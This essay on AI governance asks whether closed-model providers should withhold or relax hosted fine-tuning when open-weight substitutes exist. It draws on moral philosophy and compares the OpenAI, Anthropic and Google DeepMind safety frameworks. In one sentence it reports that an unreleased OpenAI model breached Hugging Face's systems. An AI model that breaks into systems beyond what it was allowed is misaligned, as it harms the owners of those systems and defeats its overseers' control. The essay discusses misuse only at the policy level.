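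In the invented example with a 7-month lag, giving the closed model only to defenders for the first three months averts about 26 attacks. If the developer then releases the model to everyone but withholds tuning until month 7, the tuning restriction averts about 23 more. A provider shouldn't credit the restriction with all 50, because holding the model back has already averted some of the attacks that the restriction would otherwise have averted.

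Developers of open-weight models can also delay a release. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights because of the risk of cyberattacks and published them later. In the invented example, postponing an open release by two weeks at the 4-month mark prevents about three more attacks, as long as the closed model's provider still withholds tuning and no other open-weight model is as good. A short delay helps more if the developer uses it to fix specific flaws. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400, though this doesn't mean users have received fixes.

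Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back. AISI says the growing hacking ability of open-weight models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". But the provider of a closed model can lift a restriction later if open-weight models catch up or defenders finish their work.

Opening a hosted tuning service is also mostly reversible. Suppose the provider in the invented example lets anyone tune the model, sees the first attacks and withdraws the service after a month. Attackers have succeeded about 10 times by then. If the open-weight model arrives at month 4, withdrawing the service still prevents about 24 of the 33 attacks that an immediate restriction would have prevented. The provider can't undo the first attacks or recover the answers that people saved.

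## Does another developer's release justify relaxing a restriction?

A provider that withholds tuning of a closed model may later see another developer publish an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. The argument from replaceability is that the provider should then drop the restriction:

1. Withholding tuning costs honest customers something.
2. Every attacker the provider turns away can do the same harm, just as easily, with the other model.
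3. So the customers bear a cost and nobody is safer.

This argument works even if the harm is enormous, because the restriction doesn't reduce it. The restriction could even make people less safe if its side effects are large. No provider can monitor an attacker who moves to private machines, and a careful company that loses business to careless ones has less money for safety research.

The second step is the weak point. It is nearly true for tuning GPT-4.1, which open-weight models overtook long ago, but it is false for attackers who can't run a large open-weight model and for tasks at which closed models are still well ahead.

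### Glover's bandits and the replies

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his cases is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because otherwise someone else would take it.

Glover separated that excuse from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. To argue against that claim, he imagined 100 armed bandits raiding a village where 100 people are eating lunch, each with a bowl of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice one missing bean, so every bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, yet the whole village goes hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one stolen lunch per bandit.

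He was more sympathetic to the scientist's excuse. He thought it could succeed when refusing really would change nothing, but that people often conclude this too quickly because they overlook side effects. For example, a provider that opens up tuning may give the next provider a reason to do the same.

Some people would refuse the weapons job even if refusing changed nothing, and Glover suspected them of being possessive about their own virtue. Bernard Williams replied in *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence* (1976) that a person can refuse because of what the work is, without thinking about their own virtue. A company could decline to tune models for possible attackers on the same grounds. It couldn't then claim that its refusal protects the public, and its customers would face restrictions for the sake of its principles.

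Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) includes a case in which two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the harm would have happened without it. Two companies that offer attackers equally good tools are in a similar position, since neither adds anything to what the other provides, yet the attacks still happen. This is a good reason for the companies to act together, but it doesn't show that either could prevent an attack by acting alone.

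Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), argues from uncertainty instead. Buying one chicken usually doesn't affect how many chickens a farm raises, but it has a small chance of triggering a large order, and that chance is a reason not to buy it. Similarly, a provider rarely knows that an attacker will find a substitute. Suppose an attacker plans $10 million of damage. There is a 90% chance that an open-weight model would work equally well, and otherwise the attack would fail. Withholding tuning then prevents $1 million of damage on average. The provider can't treat 90% as certainty, though it may still find that the restriction would cost its customers more than $1 million.

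### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the most explicit version of the argument in a developer's policy. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could significantly increase an existing risk of such harm, and requires strong safeguards before release. It rates a model "Critical" if it could create a new kind of severe threat, and requires safeguards during development too.

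OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then make the adjustment only if:

- it judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim

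The requirement to stay more protective is easy to meet when the other model is open-weight, because a hosted tuning service that checks identity and screens training data is already more protective than a download. OpenAI could weaken those checks a great deal and still meet the requirement. The decision then depends almost entirely on whether the change would meaningfully increase overall risk, and OpenAI doesn't define "meaningfully". In the earlier invented example, where hosted tuning added 2.5 successful attacks per 100 attackers, readers could disagree about whether the increase was meaningful.

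The provision also doesn't explicitly require the two models to be equally dangerous. If another developer released a model rated High for hacking, OpenAI could in principle adjust all its hacking requirements, including those for Critical models. The condition on overall risk should prevent that, since a weaker open-weight model is a poor substitute for a Critical one. The distinction between High and Critical has mattered since September 2026, when OpenAI first rated one of its models, Astra, Critical for hacking, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

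OpenAI can also take other developers into account without meeting these conditions. Its Safety Advisory Group, which recommends whether to release a model, considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to publicly acknowledge when that baseline affects an ordinary decision, so outsiders might never learn that a competitor's release had made OpenAI more willing to accept a risk.

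Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting this framework after an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face's systems. On 1 September, OpenAI still applied the existing version to Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, described new safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and said the company was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the replacement framework yet, so the conditions for responding to a competitor could still change.

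### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development and deployment if it couldn't implement adequate safeguards, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. It dropped that approach in February 2026. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated July, explains the change with a version of the replaceability argument. If one developer paused while others continued, Anthropic argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

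Anthropic now relies on disclosure and approval. It promises to disclose in regular Risk Reports when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi sums up this comparison with other developers as "you should see the other guy".

If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must publish further analysis, including a comparison with competitors, how that comparison affected the decision, the benefits of going ahead, and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy normally decide, but if the comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

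Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes account of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Published weights fit that description better than a competitor's hosted service, which the competitor could still restrict or withdraw. When Anthropic uses this argument, it doesn't require its own safeguards to stay ahead of the other developer's.

Some of Anthropic's safeguards don't depend on what competitors release. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, the company says it will maintain or improve its current protections, which include classifiers and access controls for trusted users. Its policy has no separate threshold for hacking, although that is the field with the best evidence on what open-weight models can do.

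Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, allows the company to consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models whenever it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. The company reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The framework doesn't attach OpenAI's conditions to this step. Google DeepMind also accepts a level of security for its weights that matches or exceeds the level applied to similar models elsewhere.

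Another developer's release is a weaker reason to relax restrictions on hosted tuning than on ordinary access. Two models with similar benchmark scores may not be equally useful to an attacker after tuning, and the attacker may not be able to run both.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| When other developers' models count | After a High or Critical release without comparable safeguards, and as background in any safeguards decision | When industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies on its small share of it | When judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
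| Must its safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's? | Yes, for a formal adjustment | No | No |
| Must it tell the public? | Yes, for a formal adjustment | Yes, in a Risk Report that it may redact | Not as a condition of the comparison |
| Does it address customers' fine-tuning? | Yes | No | Not in its rules for accepting risk |

In its framework, OpenAI gives "enabling finetuning" and releasing a model's weights as examples of changes that can require a new assessment of an existing model. It also lists fine-tuning access among the permissions it can vary according to how much it trusts a customer. OpenAI can therefore already offer tuning to some customers and refuse it to others under the framework.

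Google DeepMind's rules for reassessing a model focus on whether a new version has become more capable, so letting customers fine-tune an existing model wouldn't clearly trigger a reassessment. Anthropic's policy has no rule about customer fine-tuning, though its promise to keep classifiers on models with dangerous biological knowledge would presumably cover tuned versions.

None of these provisions would have mattered much for GPT-4.1. In April 2025, the month it released that model, OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models couldn't yet pose severe risks, even without safeguards. The provisions matter for newer models, which OpenAI has never let self-serve customers tune.

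### How the baseline drifts

Suppose that companies make ten releases in a row, and that each is 5% riskier than the one before. Someone who compares each release with its predecessor approves all ten, because 5% seems small. After ten releases, risk has reached

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

times its original level, an increase of 63%. It passes double the original level at the fifteenth release. If each release instead added 5% of the *original* risk, the increase after ten would be 50%, which is still far more than anyone approved in a single decision.

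The releases add up like the beans taken in Glover's village. Each company can truthfully report that it added little, without any company ever deciding whether the combined 63% increase is acceptable.

Drift is a serious objection to approving each step on the grounds that it is small. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a step makes no difference. If an open-weight developer would have raised risk by 63% whatever anyone else did, a hosted provider that followed a step behind would not have prevented any harm by stopping. But the two claims are hard to separate because companies respond to each other. A provider may relax its rules because of an open-weight release, and the next open-weight developer may then cite the provider's change as a justification.

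OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective limits this process. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, with one company at 90 and another at 60, the rule would let the first drop to 61. The second, if bound by the same rule, couldn't use that 61 to justify dropping to 55, because it would have to stay above 61. The two companies therefore couldn't push each other below the level of the weaker one. But if a third developer with no such rule published weights with safeguards close to 0, the requirement would let both companies drop almost as far. Only OpenAI's condition on overall risk could then limit the decline.

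Google DeepMind's provision doesn't include such a floor. Two companies that used only that reasoning could each cite the other's weak safeguards to justify its own, though both would still have to judge the remaining risk acceptable.

### What the remedies would demand

One remedy is to compare every release with what was available on the same fixed date. Developers already do this when they decide how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's High level for biology compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons uses a baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. But both companies can still use a moving baseline when they choose safeguards, so a company can relax the safeguards on a model that is still dangerous by its fixed baseline.

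Testers who compare a model against a fixed date have to estimate what people could do without later AI. They might give a control group only older tools, but this gets harder as AI spreads through search engines and laboratory software. A fixed date also isn't enough to decide whether to withhold tuning. A tuned GPT-4.1 might look risky compared with what people could do in 2021, even though withholding it today would stop almost no one. A company needs to compare against the fixed date to see how far risk has risen, and against the tools available now to see what a restriction would prevent.

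Another remedy is to limit total risk. Suppose a regulator allowed risk to rise 20% above today's level. If each release raised risk by 5%, the first three would raise it by about 16%, and the fourth would take it past the limit. The regulator would have to measure total risk, which nobody can yet do well, and decide which companies could make the three releases. Allowing them first come, first served would reward haste. The limit would also have to cover open-weight releases, or a foreign developer could use up the whole allowance and leave hosted providers responsible for a risk they couldn't reduce.

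Joint commitments address replaceability more directly because they remove the substitute. Google DeepMind notes that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. Anthropic has promised to match or exceed its competitors' overall risk reduction if it has strong evidence that they all have strong safety measures. That promise covers only models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Because it depends on every competitor being careful, it doesn't help when one of them publishes a dangerous model.

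In December, OpenAI called for shared capability thresholds, according to the RBC-Ukraine news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold, so that cautious companies wouldn't suffer commercially. The proposal is about superhuman AI, but the same approach could apply to fine-tuning.

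An agreement on hosted tuning would need only a few companies. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon could agree on the identity checks a customer must pass before tuning a frontier model, so an attacker refused by OpenAI would gain nothing by trying Microsoft. Each company would want proof that the others were complying, and competition authorities might object if they also agreed on what to sell. The agreement would not cover the largest open-weight models unless their developers, most of them Chinese, joined too. It would help most where open-weight models still lag behind closed ones, because an attacker's best alternative there is another hosted service.

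### What public bodies say

In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration judged open-weight models by the risks and benefits they add beyond closed models and other technology. It found too little evidence to justify restricting them at the time, or to rule out restrictions later, and advised the government to monitor the risks. It also warned that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to release another equally unsafe one. President Biden had requested the report in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The models the agency considered were far weaker than today's, so its recommendation is poor evidence about current risk, but its warning still applies to anyone using the replaceability argument.

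The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports the concern about drift, noting that small increases can accumulate. It doesn't recommend policies, so it doesn't choose between a fixed baseline and the other remedies.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act. It lets a developer do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must know enough about the reference model to make the comparison, and must have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must not be meaningfully more capable on relevant tests or bring new kinds of serious risk.

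Under the code, a provider can save work by showing that its model resembles a safe one. The replaceability argument relies instead on the existence of a dangerous model. An open-weight model that helps with cyberattacks on request would be a poor reference model under the code, even though the provider could download it and study it closely.

OpenAI applies the code through a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI uses the "similarly safe or safer" category to decide when it can skip a six-monthly update to its report on a model. The framework doesn't provide for relaxing safeguards after a competitor's release. OpenAI says it won't deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is unacceptable. So if it relaxed its tuning rules because of an open-weight release, it would still have to justify the remaining risk to European regulators.
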